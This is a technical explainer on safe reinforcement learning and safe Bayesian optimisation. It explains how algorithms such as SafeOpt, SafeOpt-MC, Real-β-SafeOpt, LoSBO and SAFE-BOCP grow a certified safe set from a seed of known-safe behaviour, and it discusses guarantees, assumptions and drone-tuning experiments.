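# Offline safe reinforcement learning and the use of a seed set of known safe behaviour

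## Online, offline and seeded safe learning: the settings and the terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner or agent, improves its behaviour by acting, observing the result and collecting a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the behaviour to stay within a limit on harm, such as a minimum distance from obstacles. One family of methods keeps the learner within this limit even while it is learning, starting from a *seed set*, a small collection of behaviour that the designers take to be safe. The learner tries only behaviour in the *safe set*, which is everything it can currently show to be safe, and each result extends that set. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses recordings and runs no experiments.

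Both routes may be open for tuning a drone controller. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) tuned two gains of a quadrotor's position controller. One gain sets how strongly the vehicle corrects position errors, and the other sets how strongly it damps its own speed. The search range included gains that would certainly have caused a crash. The researchers started with one pair of gains that they knew flew poorly but stably. An algorithm then chose which pairs to test next, each in a five-second flight with a one-metre change of position. After 30 flights, it had found a fast, smooth controller without breaking the safety constraint, which excluded gains that performed significantly worse than the starting pair.

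Suppose the same team also had a year of flight logs, made while various people adjusted the gains by hand. The exact meaning of "safe", when the drone may fly, and what the logs contain would determine whether a method that grows a safe set from a seed still applies, and what the team would have to assume about the logs before relying on them.

### Rewards, costs and constraints

The usual model of a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step $t$ the system is in a state $s_t$ (for the drone, its position, speed and tilt) and the learner takes an action $a_t$. The system then moves to a new state with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, which depends only on the current state and action, and the learner receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

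Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost $c(s_t, a_t)$, which counts harm. The result is a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), in which the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

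The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) keeps reward and cost separate, because an agent that maximised reward minus cost could make up for harmful behaviour with a high reward.

The formal setup for controller tuning is simpler. A whole flight counts as one trial, and the input is the pair of gains $a$. An unknown function $g(a)$ measures safety, and the requirement is $g(a) \ge 0$. Unlike a cost, which should be low, $g$ should be high. The *safety margin* is how far a measured value lies on the safe side of its threshold.

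The CMDP formula is only one way of writing a safety constraint. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven, and three types matter most here:

- **Every action or state.** The cost must stay under a threshold at every step, $c(s_t,a_t) \le \xi$, with probability 1.
- **Expected total cost.** The average over many episodes must stay within the budget, $J_c(\pi) \le d$.
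- **Probability of any violation.** The chance that an episode enters an unsafe state even once must stay below a small number, $\Pr(\text{some } s_t \text{ is unsafe}) \le p$.

A policy can meet a budget on expected cost and still violate a requirement to avoid unsafe states. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends in a hazard zone, without discounting, and the budget is 25 per episode. A policy that enters the zone in half of its episodes, and spends 50 steps there each time, has an expected cost of exactly 25 and so meets the budget.

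The chance of any violation in an episode can't exceed the expected number of violations, so a bound on the expected number also bounds the chance. If the expected number is at most 0.01 per episode, the chance is at most 1%. With a budget of 25, this bound is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Limiting the expected number to 0.01 is also often much stricter than necessary to keep the chance at 1%. A policy that spends 100 steps in the zone in one episode out of 100 has a 1% chance of violation, but its expected number of violations is 1, which is 100 times the limit.

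Five of the six offline methods in Wachi and colleagues' table constrain the expected total cost, while methods that grow a safe set of states from a seed mostly require safety at every step. A team combining a seed with the output of an offline method may therefore find that the two satisfy different constraints.

"Safe" here means that behaviour meets a stated, measurable constraint. Alignment researchers have disputed whether "safe exploration" in this sense, which focuses on accidents, fits powerful AI systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) separates mistakes, where a system does not know that it is causing harm, from misalignment, where it does, and leaves mistakes to standard safety engineering.

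### When the learner may act

The same constraint can apply at different times. *Online safe learning* means learning by acting in the real system while the constraint applies throughout. *Offline safe learning* means learning a policy from a fixed data set, with no new interaction before deployment. A growing body of work starts with offline learning and then continues online.

| Setting | What the learner starts with | When harm can occur |
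|---|---|---|
| Online from a seed | A seed set and permission to experiment | In any trial, above all in the early ones, when data are scarce |
| Offline only | A fixed data set | Never in training; from the first deployment onwards |
| Offline, then online | A data set, plus a policy or seed set that rests on it | At the switch to the real system and in every later episode |

Online methods such as constrained policy optimisation, one of the best-known algorithms for CMDPs, may execute many unsafe actions before they converge, according to *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025). The survey's table lists no safety guarantee for constrained policy optimisation, either during training or after it. A seed set is meant to prevent unsafe actions early in training.

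In the offline setting, the danger comes after training, when the new policy is used. The data come from a *behaviour policy*, the policy or mixture of policies in control during recording. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) gives a typical definition of the setting, in which the behaviour policy is unknown and the data contain both safe and unsafe trajectories. A trajectory is the record of one episode. Many methods add a second constraint, $D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) \le \epsilon$, which keeps the new policy $\pi$ statistically close to the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$, because there is little evidence about cost far from the recorded behaviour. The *coverage* of the data is how well they represent the states and actions that a new policy would visit.

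Several offline methods in the survey's table guarantee safety during training but not for the finished policy. Any offline method can offer this guarantee, however poor its final policy, because it runs no experiments during training. Wachi and colleagues observe that offline policies are often either unsafe or overly cautious in practice, because it is hard to judge one policy from data that another produced.

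The combined setting is probably closest to how organisations work. The book *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common sequence in which a policy starts from logs, passes through simulation, and then runs in shadow mode, where engineers compare its proposed actions with those of the existing controller without carrying them out. Cautious online updates come last. During this process, the learned policy may choose actions that the logs do not contain, the environment may change after training, and the updates may break the constraint. Wendl and colleagues therefore require the policy to stay within budget in every online episode but tolerate poor reward during learning.

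### Three things that "known safe" can mean

The drone team's year of logs could supply a seed of very different quality, depending on what somebody wrote down.

The most informative record is a **point with a measured safety value**. For each flight, the log would show the gains and a measurement such as the smallest distance to an obstacle. The measurement gives a safety margin, which can show that nearby points are safe too. Suppose a pair of gains has a margin of 2 and the safety function has a *Lipschitz constant* of 10, meaning that its value changes by at most 10 per unit of distance between inputs. Every pair within a distance of 0.2 is then also safe, even if it was never flown. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that in robotics a safe first point with poor performance often comes from a simulation or expert knowledge, so a seed does not always need a log.

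If a single controller flew the drone all year, the team has a **policy with a known cost**. Its average cost over many flights is a fair estimate of $J_c$ if conditions stay the same. A low average can hide a few dangerous places, so it does not show which individual states or actions are safe. The team can still use the controller as a *safe baseline policy*, either as a fallback or as a standard of comparison for a new policy. Wendl and colleagues use such a policy as a fallback, and make the demanding assumption that it meets the constraint under every model of the dynamics consistent with the prior knowledge. *Hi-CoLA* (2026), a paper on controlling flexible bus routes, uses the baseline for comparison and defines safety differently, as a guarantee against regression. The new policy's expected performance may fall below the baseline's only with a small stated probability. If the baseline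 causes harm, a new policy can pass this test and still cause the same harm.

Often the logs hold only **trajectories labelled safe** or unsafe, with no record of how close each run came to its limit. A safe label means that the run ended within its limit, possibly by luck, and doesn't show what would have happened had the controller acted slightly differently. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) trained a policy on fifteen simulated robot tasks to imitate only trajectories that had truly stayed within budget. The policy stayed within budget on twelve tasks, but its mean cost was about 33 against a budget of 25 on a navigation task, PointButton2, and 37 against 20 on a swimming task, although the swimming result varied widely between training runs. A policy trained only on safe examples can still exceed the budget because small imitation errors can lead it to states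 that the examples never visited.

### Gaussian processes and confidence intervals

A learner needs to predict values at untested points from measured ones, with a reliable estimate of the uncertainty in each prediction. Most methods that grow a safe set get both from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model of an unknown function that treats its values at any finite collection of inputs as jointly normally distributed. A *kernel* $k(a,a')$ specifies how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. This relationship is usually stronger when the inputs are closer.

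After $n$ noisy measurements $\hat{g}_1, \dots, \hat{g}_n$ the model gives, for any input $a$, a normal distribution with this mean and variance:

$$\mu_n(a) = \mathbf{k}_n(a)\,(\mathbf{K}_n + \sigma^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1}\,\hat{\mathbf{g}}_n$$

$$\sigma_n^2(a) = k(a,a) - \mathbf{k}_n(a)\,(\mathbf{K}_n + \sigma^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}_n(a)^{\top}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{g}}_n$ is the list of measurements, $\mathbf{k}_n(a)$ lists the kernel values between $a$ and each measured input, $\mathbf{K}_n$ holds the kernel values among the measured inputs, $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise. The mean is a weighted combination of past measurements, usually with the largest weights on those taken near $a$. The variance starts at its prior value $k(a,a)$ and shrinks near measured inputs.

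The learner then forms a *confidence interval*, $\mu_n(a) \pm \beta^{1/2}\sigma_n(a)$, where $\beta^{1/2}$ scales the width. It counts $a$ as safe if the lower end of the interval is at or above zero. Judging an option by the worst outcome consistent with the data is called *pessimism*.

The kernel from the drone experiment, in which each gain had a length-scale of 0.05, illustrates the effect. This example assumes a prior standard deviation of 1, measurement noise of 0.1, and a single flight with a measured margin of 2. If one gain changes by 0.02, the kernel gives a correlation of 0.85 with the measured point. The predicted margin is 1.68 with a standard deviation of 0.54, and with a width factor of 2 the interval runs from 0.60 to 2.75, so the new pair counts as safe. If the gain changes by 0.05, the correlation falls to 0.48 and the interval runs from −0.80 to 2.71. The predicted margin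 is still positive, but the learner may not fly this pair yet because the interval extends below zero. SafeOpt, the algorithm that Berkenkamp's team extended, repeats this kind of inference after every trial.

The two formulas don't depend on who chose the inputs, so they can use a logged flight just as they use a test flight, if the log records the gains and a measured margin. If the log has only a label instead of a measured margin, using it would at least need a different model of the observations.

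The intervals are only as good as the width factor. Berkenkamp and colleagues give a choice for which all intervals contain the true function, at all inputs and in all trials together, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\beta^{1/2} = B + 4\sigma\sqrt{\Gamma + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}$$

$\Gamma$ is the most information that the measurements so far could have yielded about the function, and $\sigma$ now bounds the size of the noise. $B$ is the *RKHS (reproducing kernel Hilbert space) norm bound*, an upper limit on the function's complexity relative to the chosen kernel. The formula does not require the function to be random, and it holds even if an adversary picked the function, as long as its norm stays under $B$.

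### The parts of a guarantee

A safety guarantee specifies an event, the probability of that event, and the assumptions under which the guarantee holds. Four of the works above offer guarantees with "high probability", but they guarantee quite different things.

| Work | Promised event | Probability | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | Every setting tried meets every constraint, over the whole run | At least $1-\delta$ | Truly safe seed set; RKHS norm bound; well-behaved noise |
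| Wendl and colleagues | Expected cost stays within budget in every online episode | At least $1-\delta$ | Safe prior policy; known Lipschitz constants and norm bound; Gaussian noise; well-calibrated model |
| Wachi and colleagues | Expected cost stays within the threshold for every policy setting deployed | At least $1-\Delta$ | One setting known to be safe; accurate Gaussian process model; Lipschitz cost |
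| Haroon and Fleming | The method does not certify a training set in which more than a share $\alpha$ of trajectories is unsafe | At least $1-\delta$ | Correct labels on a random sample of the recorded trajectories |

Haroon and Fleming certify the training data. They report the cost of the resulting policy but state that they do not bound it, so "certified safe offline learning" does not guarantee that the robot will behave safely. In their main experiments $\alpha$ is 0.25, so up to a quarter of the trajectories in a certified training set may be unsafe.

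A failure probability needs a stated scope. A 1% chance of failure per trial gives a 26% chance of at least one failure over 30 independent trials. For the drone flights, Berkenkamp and colleagues set the width factor to a constant 2 instead of the much larger theoretical value. They acknowledge that a constant roughly bounds the failure probability in each trial, not over all trials together. The 30 flights without failure support the method, but they are weak evidence of a low failure rate. Even if one treats them as independent draws, a true failure rate of nearly 10% per flight could still produce such a run one time in twenty. The certificate for training data bounds the chance that a set is both certified and bad, not the chance that a certified set is bad. With $\delta = 0.1$ and a method that certifies in only one run out of five, up to half of the certificates could be false.

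Assumptions are the hardest part to check. Measurements can show that a proposed norm bound $B$ is too small, but no finite number of them can show that it is large enough, because the function may still dip between the measured points. Refitting the kernel during the search does not solve this, because the algorithm chooses its own data, and a kernel fitted to such data can produce intervals that miss the true function. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed their kernel before the first flight for this reason. Wachi and colleagues concede that a small number of unsafe deployments may occur despite the theorem, since an accurate Gaussian process model is not always feasible.

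## How a safe set grows from a seed in Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation searches for the best input to an unknown function when only a few trials are practical. After each trial it updates a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, which it uses to choose the next input. A standard version, GP-UCB, tries the input with the highest upper confidence bound. This tends to find good inputs quickly, but it can also try unsafe ones, such as controller gains that would crash a drone. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that tries only inputs it has already certified as safe.

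SafeOpt uses one function to measure both performance and safety. In spinal cord therapy, for instance, doctors want the strongest muscle response to electrical stimulation, and a response below some minimum counts as harm. If $f(x)$ is the performance of input $x$ and $h$ is the minimum safe performance, the safety function is $g(x) = f(x) - h$, and $x$ is safe when $g(x) \ge 0$. The inputs form a finite set $D$, such as a grid of controller gains.

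### One round of SafeOpt

The designers supply a seed set $S_0$, a kernel for the Gaussian process and a Lipschitz constant $L$. At the start of round $t$, SafeOpt computes a confidence interval for $g(x)$ at every input. It intersects this interval with those from earlier rounds, so the resulting interval $[\ell_t(x), u_t(x)]$ can only shrink. The interval starts as $[0, \infty)$ for a member of the seed set and as the whole real line for any other input. The algorithm therefore relies solely on the designers' judgement that a seed is safe, and never removes it from the safe set, however badly it performs in a trial.

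SafeOpt then updates the safe set:

$$S_t = \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \{x' \in D : \ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge 0\}$$

Here $d(x,x')$ is the distance between two inputs. A new input $x'$ enters the safe set if some $x$ already in the set has a lower bound $\ell_t(x)$ of at least $L\,d(x,x')$, the most that $g$ can fall between $x$ and $x'$. If the interval and the Lipschitz constant are both correct, then $g(x') \ge g(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge \ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge 0$, so $x'$ is safe.

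Noise reduces the radius that can be certified as safe around a tested point. With $L = 10$, for instance, a measured margin of 2 with a lower bound of 1.5 gives a radius of 0.15 instead of 0.2. Repeating a trial at $x$ narrows the confidence interval there, so the safe set can grow even when the learner tests no new points.

Testing every certified input would waste trials. SafeOpt therefore chooses from two subsets of the safe set. The *expanders* are inputs that would enlarge the safe set if their true value were as high as the upper bound allows:

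$$G_t = \{x \in S_t : u_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge 0 \text{ for some } x' \notin S_t\}$$

The *maximisers* are inputs that could still turn out to be the best:

$$M_t = \{x \in S_t : u_t(x) \ge \max_{x' \in S_t} \ell_t(x')\}$$

An input outside $M_t$ has an upper bound below some other input's lower bound, so it can't be the best. SafeOpt tries the input with the widest interval in either subset, records the result and starts the next round. The safe set may stay the same for several rounds while the intervals narrow, then grow once a lower bound is high enough.

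To test whether sampling expanders helps, Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always samples the safe input with the highest upper bound. They ran both for 100 trials on 100 random functions, with 100 safe seeds for each function. SafeOpt came closer on average to the best reachable value. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck because it didn't sample low-value inputs at the edge of the safe set, which would have expanded the set.

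### A run that stops at an unsafe gap

A small example without noise shows how far this process can go. Let the inputs be the numbers from 0 to 10. The safety function $g$ equals 1 on $[0,2]$, falls linearly to −1 at 4, stays there until 6, rises linearly to 1 at 8 and stays at 1. The truly safe inputs are $[0,3]$ and $[7,10]$. The learner is given the correct Lipschitz constant, 1, and the seed $x = 1$. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the learner derives its bounds from the Lipschitz constant alone, without a Gaussian process.

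| Trial | Measured $g$ | Safe set afterwards | Expanders left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 1$ | 1 | $[0,2]$ | Inputs above 1, up to 2 |
| $x = 2$ | 1 | $[0,3]$ | Inputs above 2, up to 3 |
| $x = 3$ | 0 | $[0,3]$ | None |

After the first trial, $g(2)$ could be anything from 0 to 2. A value of 2 would certify everything up to 4, so $x = 2$ is an expander, and no input has a wider interval. The interval at $x = 0$ is just as wide, but a trial there could only help to find the maximum. The trial at $x = 2$ gives a value of 1, which extends the safe set to 3. A trial at $x = 3$ wouldn't extend it further, because there is no margin left there. Trials between 2 and 3 wouldn't either, because the margin at $x$ is $3 - x$, which is exactly the distance to 3.

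The learner never reaches $[7,10]$, although half of all safe inputs lie there. To certify $x = 7$ directly from $x = 3$, it would need a margin of 4, and it can't get there in smaller steps because every input between them is unsafe. A second seed at 8, perhaps from a flight log, would let it explore that region too.

The choice of $L$ matters too. If the designers underestimate it and set $L = 0.5$, the measured value of 1 at $x = 2$ certifies everything up to 4, where the true value is −1, and the learner may then test an unsafe input, which can cause a crash. If they overestimate it and set $L = 2$, the learner needs more trials. The first trial extends the safe set only to 1.5, later ones extend it to 2, 2.5 and 2.75, and from then on each one halves the remaining distance to 3.

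### The reachable safe set and the theorem

Sui and colleagues describe this limit with a *reachability operator*. Suppose that the learner can measure $g$ only to within an error of $\epsilon$. From a set $S$ of safe inputs, one step of certification then gives

$$R_\epsilon(S) = S \cup \{x' \in D : g(x) - \epsilon - L\,d(x,x') \ge 0 \text{ for some } x \in S\}.$$

The *reachable safe set* $\bar{R}_\epsilon(S_0)$ is the result of starting from the seed and applying the operator until the set stops changing. In the example, $\bar{R}_0$ is $[0,3]$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ the reachable set shrinks to $[0, 2.8]$, because the learner can no longer use the last 0.2 of margin. With $\epsilon = 1$ it is just the seed.

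The best that SafeOpt aims for is the highest performance inside this set, $f^*_\epsilon = \max_{x \in \bar{R}_\epsilon(S_0)} f(x)$. The theorem makes two statements, which hold together with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

- Every input that SafeOpt tries is safe, from the first trial onwards.
- After $t^*$ trials, the input that SafeOpt recommends has a performance of at least $f^*_\epsilon - \epsilon$.

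The number $t^*$ is the smallest that satisfies

$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}\,\gamma_{t^*}} \ge \frac{C_1\,(|\bar{R}_0(S_0)| + 1)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $|\bar{R}_0(S_0)|$ is the number of inputs in the reachable set, $\beta_t$ is the square of the width factor in the confidence interval, $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements could give about the function, and $C_1$ depends on the noise. Halving $\epsilon$ makes the right-hand side four times as large. Stopping before $t^*$ keeps the safety guarantee but does not guarantee that the best input's value is close to $f^*_\epsilon$.

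The proof of the second statement follows the algorithm's stages. While the safe set stays the same, the trials reduce the largest uncertainty among the expanders and maximisers. Once the uncertainty at every expander is below $\epsilon$, either the next update enlarges the safe set or it already contains $\bar{R}_\epsilon(S_0)$. Because $D$ is finite, the safe set can grow only finitely many times.

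"Near-optimal" here refers only to the reachable set. Suppose that $g$ in the example kept rising after 8 and reached 3 at 10. SafeOpt would still recommend an input with a value near 1. This would satisfy the theorem, but the user would have no sign that a better input existed.

The assumptions are a Lipschitz constant, a bound on the RKHS norm, bounded noise and a safe seed. The paper's introduction to the problem requires only that the seed set contain at least one safe input, while its theorem requires every member to be safe. The two requirements are equivalent for a single hand-picked seed, but a designer who supplies fifty has to ensure that all of them are safe.

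Sui and colleagues also give a more aggressive rule, which certifies an input if its own confidence interval lies above the threshold, even when the Lipschitz rule would not certify it. A variant of the theorem covers this rule, but uses the size of the whole domain $D$ instead of the size of the reachable set. They add that one can drop the Lipschitz constant in practice. This wouldn't help the learner in the example if the kernel's length-scale is short compared with the gap, because confidence intervals far from any measurement are too wide to certify anything.

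### Several constraints, and tests on a drone

The first tests of SafeOpt used recorded data. Sui and colleagues had 351 measurements of muscle activity from rats with spinal cord injuries, covering 126 electrode placements. SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable set and very rarely picked an unsafe setting, whereas GP-UCB quickly violated the safety threshold. Results were similar for film recommendations, where a film counted as unsafe if the user had rated it below the average of all ratings. In the spinal test, the researchers fitted the kernel to the recorded stimulations, but a team treating its first patient would not have such data.

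A single function for both performance and safety can be a poor fit for robots, since a controller that follows its target closely may still overshoot or shake the vehicle. Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the algorithm to several safety functions $g_1, \dots, g_q$, separate from performance, and called it SafeOpt-MC. An input enters the safe set only if it passes the Lipschitz rule for every constraint, though the neighbour used to certify it may differ between constraints. An input counts as an expander if it could extend the certified region for at least one constraint. The algorithm next tries the expander or maximiser with the widest interval for any of the functions. The original algorithm's theorem carries over to SafeOpt-MC.

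In the 30 flights with the linear controller, both gains ranged from −0.6 to 0.1, and the search started at −0.4 for each. The first few trials stayed close to the starting pair and established where the safe region lay. The algorithm then took larger steps to extend the region, and finally tested a finer grid around the best gains.

In the next experiment, the team switched to a nonlinear controller with two parameters, a time constant and a damping ratio, which started at 0.9 and 0.8. A shorter time constant makes the drone react more aggressively. As before, they defined safety through performance alone, this time using the average position error. The algorithm classified time constants as low as 0.3 as safe because aggressive controllers move quickly to the target. But these controllers also amplify measurement noise, and the researchers stopped the experiment after a serious crash. The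 constraint did not describe what makes a drone crash, and no confidence interval can correct for that.

The team then added a second constraint, limiting the drone's angular velocity to 0.5 radians per second. With it, the search stopped before violating either constraint and found a better controller at higher damping ratios. The manoeuvre is difficult to fly below 0.4 radians per second, so the safety margin was typically smaller than the measurement noise's assumed standard deviation of 0.1 radians per second.

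In a third task the drone followed a circle with a radius of one metre at one metre per second. The constraints were an average position error of at most 0.2 metres and the same limit on angular velocity as before. The starting controller lagged behind the target and flew too small a circle. The optimised one tracked it well, again without a violation. The researchers then treated speed as a *context*, an outside condition that the model includes but the optimiser does not choose. A kernel over speeds let results at one speed count as evidence about nearby speeds. They raised the speed to 1.8 metres per second by always flying at the highest speed for which the model had identified safe parameters. Above that speed, the controller would have broken the limit on position error.

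The main theorem doesn't cover these flights. For the experiments, the team dropped the Lipschitz constant and used only the Gaussian process intervals to certify gains as safe. They prove that this version is safe if the intervals are valid, but they don't prove that it explores the whole reachable set. The linear-control flights used a fixed width factor of 2, which doesn't ensure that the intervals are valid.

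### Confidence widths in practice

Engineers avoid the theoretical width because it makes inputs very hard to certify as safe. Sui and colleagues' theorem uses $\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta)$, where $B$ bounds the squared RKHS norm. At the 30th trial with $\delta = 0.05$, the width factor $\beta_t^{1/2}$ is about 280 even if $\gamma_t$ is only 1 and $B$ is negligible. Certifying an input with a predicted margin of 2 would then require a standard deviation below about 0.007. Under this rule, the drone experiment might never have moved beyond its first pair of gains.

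Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, examined what happens when engineers replace the formula with a constant. They found constants of 2, 3 and 4 in published work. To the best of their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used a heuristic of this kind, and they infer that the original experiments did too. A constant may work well, but the safety theorem no longer applies.

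They first tested whether intervals with a factor of 2 contain the true function. They generated 100 functions with an RKHS norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. On average, the function left its interval somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 cases, with a standard deviation of 3,882 between functions, so the intervals failed rarely for some functions and very often for others. This check is harsher than a real run because the measurements came from $[0,1]$ while the check covered $[-2,2]$. Some of the misses may therefore lie far from any data, where SafeOpt would be unlikely to sample.

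In their second test, which is closer to practice, they ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one of these functions, with a valid Lipschitz constant and a width factor of 2. The algorithm tried at least one unsafe input in 2,862 of those runs.

As a remedy, Fiedler and colleagues propose Real-β-SafeOpt, which is the original algorithm with a more recent formula for the width factor:

$$\beta_t^{1/2} = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\det\!\Big(\mathbf{I} + \frac{1}{\lambda}\mathbf{K}_t\Big)\right)}$$

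In this formula, $B$ bounds the norm itself, $R$ bounds the size of the noise, $\lambda$ is the noise variance that the model assumes, and $\mathbf{K}_t$ holds the kernel values among the inputs tried so far. The determinant measures how much the learner could have learned from the actual trials, so the formula does not need the large constants or the worst case over all possible trials. On the same function, with the correct norm and $\delta = 0.01$, none of the 10,000 runs tried an unsafe input.

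Fiedler and colleagues' main objection is that the formula still needs $B$. The RKHS norm measures how much a function varies, with a heavy penalty for rapid oscillation. An engineer may well know that a small change in gain can't double the tracking error, but there is no known way to turn that knowledge into a number for the norm. The engineer also can't tune $B$ by trial and error, because the constraint applies from the first trial. On the same function, 1,338 of the 10,000 runs violated the constraint when the researchers set $B$ to 2.5 instead of its true value of 10.

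A generous guess is safe but may leave the algorithm unable to move. The researchers repeated the comparison on all 100 functions, with 10,000 runs for each setting and function. Final performance is how far the function's value at the recommended input exceeds the threshold, as a percentage of the best possible margin.

| Algorithm | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation | Violations on the worst function | Final performance |
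|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, width factor 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 2.5$ (too small) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 10$ (correct) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 20$ (too large) | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

The function with 2,862 failures was the worst of the hundred. The heuristic's average violation rate, about 4%, is a fairer summary of the risk across functions, but a user can't tell in advance which sort of function a new robot will have. Even with the correct norm, nearly a third of the runs never started, and doubling the norm raised this to two thirds. A user who doesn't know the norm therefore has to trade the risk of violations against the risk that a run never starts, without knowing where the boundary between them lies.

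The kernel is another source of error. When the model's length-scale was four times too long, Real-β-SafeOpt violated the constraint despite having the correct norm. The paper reports violations in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 out of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, since the average rate can't exceed the worst function's rate, but both are far above the 1% that the theorem would allow.

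### Safety from a Lipschitz constant alone

The last row of the table belongs to an algorithm that Fiedler and colleagues designed to avoid the norm bound, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO). It certifies inputs directly from the measurements. If $y_t$ is the result of a trial at $x_t$ and the noise never exceeds $E$, the safe set grows by the rule

$$S_{t+1} = S_t \cup \{x' \in D : y_t - E - L\,d(x_t,x') \ge 0\}.$$

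The true value at $x_t$ is at least $y_t - E$, and the function can't fall at a rate greater than $L$, so every input that the rule admits is safe. In the one-dimensional example with $E = 0.1$, a trial at $x = 1$ gives a reading between 0.9 and 1.1 and certifies a radius between 0.8 and 1. Since the safe set keeps every input it has gained, repeating a trial can't shrink the certified radius, and the highest reading determines its size.

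LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process, but only to choose among inputs that the rule has already certified. A wrong kernel or poorly chosen width factor may waste trials but can't cause a safety violation. Engineers can therefore adjust both during a run, which would invalidate SafeOpt's safety argument. LoSBO's guarantee also holds with certainty, not just with high probability, as long as $L$, $E$ and the seed are correct.

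LoSBO can cause false alarms, because it may test an input whose true margin is zero and noise can push the reading below the threshold. The input is still safe, but an operator who sees the reading might trigger an emergency stop. Setting $E$ to twice the noise bound prevents this but makes the safe set grow more slowly. The researchers used this setting in their experiments.

Because LoSBO separates safety from the model, SafeOpt's second guarantee no longer applies. The proof of that guarantee needs the Gaussian process and the safe set to interact. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores some functions badly, though they found none in their tests. The test conditions favoured LoSBO in two ways. The researchers computed $L$ from the true function and added 10%, and they always placed the seed in the same unbroken safe interval as the global maximum, so no run had a better option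 across an unsafe gap.

A real team would have to get $L$ from somewhere other than trials, because estimating it from trials that must already be safe is circular. An engineer can at least reason about a limit on how fast a quantity can change from the physics of the machine, so LoSBO replaces an assumption that almost nobody can check with one that some people can. The bound on noise is often even easier to check, but it excludes Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit.

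Both SafeOpt and LoSBO also need a grid, because they find expanders and maximisers by comparing individual inputs. With 100 values per parameter, two parameters give 10,000 inputs and six give a trillion. Fiedler and colleagues describe such algorithms as impractical beyond about three dimensions. They drop the expanders and maximisers and instead search the safe set, a union of balls around past trials, for the input with the highest upper confidence bound. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* proposes choosing the safe input that is most informative under the model, which works on continuous domains and needs no separate Lipschitz constant. The safety of this method, like that of the drone experiments, depends on a correct Gaussian process.

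### Accepting violations, or modelling the function differently

If no smoothness assumption is credible, one option is to allow some safety violations. SAFE-BOCP, introduced by Zhang, Park and Simeone in 2023, does this using online conformal prediction. The user chooses a tolerable violation rate, say 10% of trials. The algorithm widens its intervals after violations and narrows them after safe trials. If violations accumulate, the intervals become so wide that only the seed set remains, and the algorithm returns to it until the violation rate has recovered. The violation rate over the run stays within the chosen limit for any function, with certainty if safety measurements are noise-free and with high probability if they are noisy.

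A violation rate of 10% permits three crashes in 30 drone flights. That may be acceptable for a cheap drone flying over a net, but the same rate would not be acceptable for a patient. Fiedler and colleagues similarly distinguish hard safety requirements from settings where a crash is merely an unsuccessful trial. They conclude that SafeOpt, as engineers run it in practice, is closer to the second group because it behaves cautiously but does not ensure that no violation occurs. Unlike SAFE-BOCP, SafeOpt with a fixed width factor of 2 has no stated limit on the violation rate.

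Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, keep the aim of avoiding violations but change the model. They assume that the unknown function is a random draw from a distribution that the user can sample. The user picks a set of basis functions, such as waves or steps, and a distribution for their coefficients. The algorithm then builds its bounds as follows:

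1. It draws random coefficients, which define one candidate function, and random values for the measurement noise.
2. It changes the coefficients by the smallest amount that makes the candidate agree with the measurements, after subtracting the drawn noise.
3. It repeats this many times, and at each input takes the lowest and highest candidate values as the lower and upper bounds.

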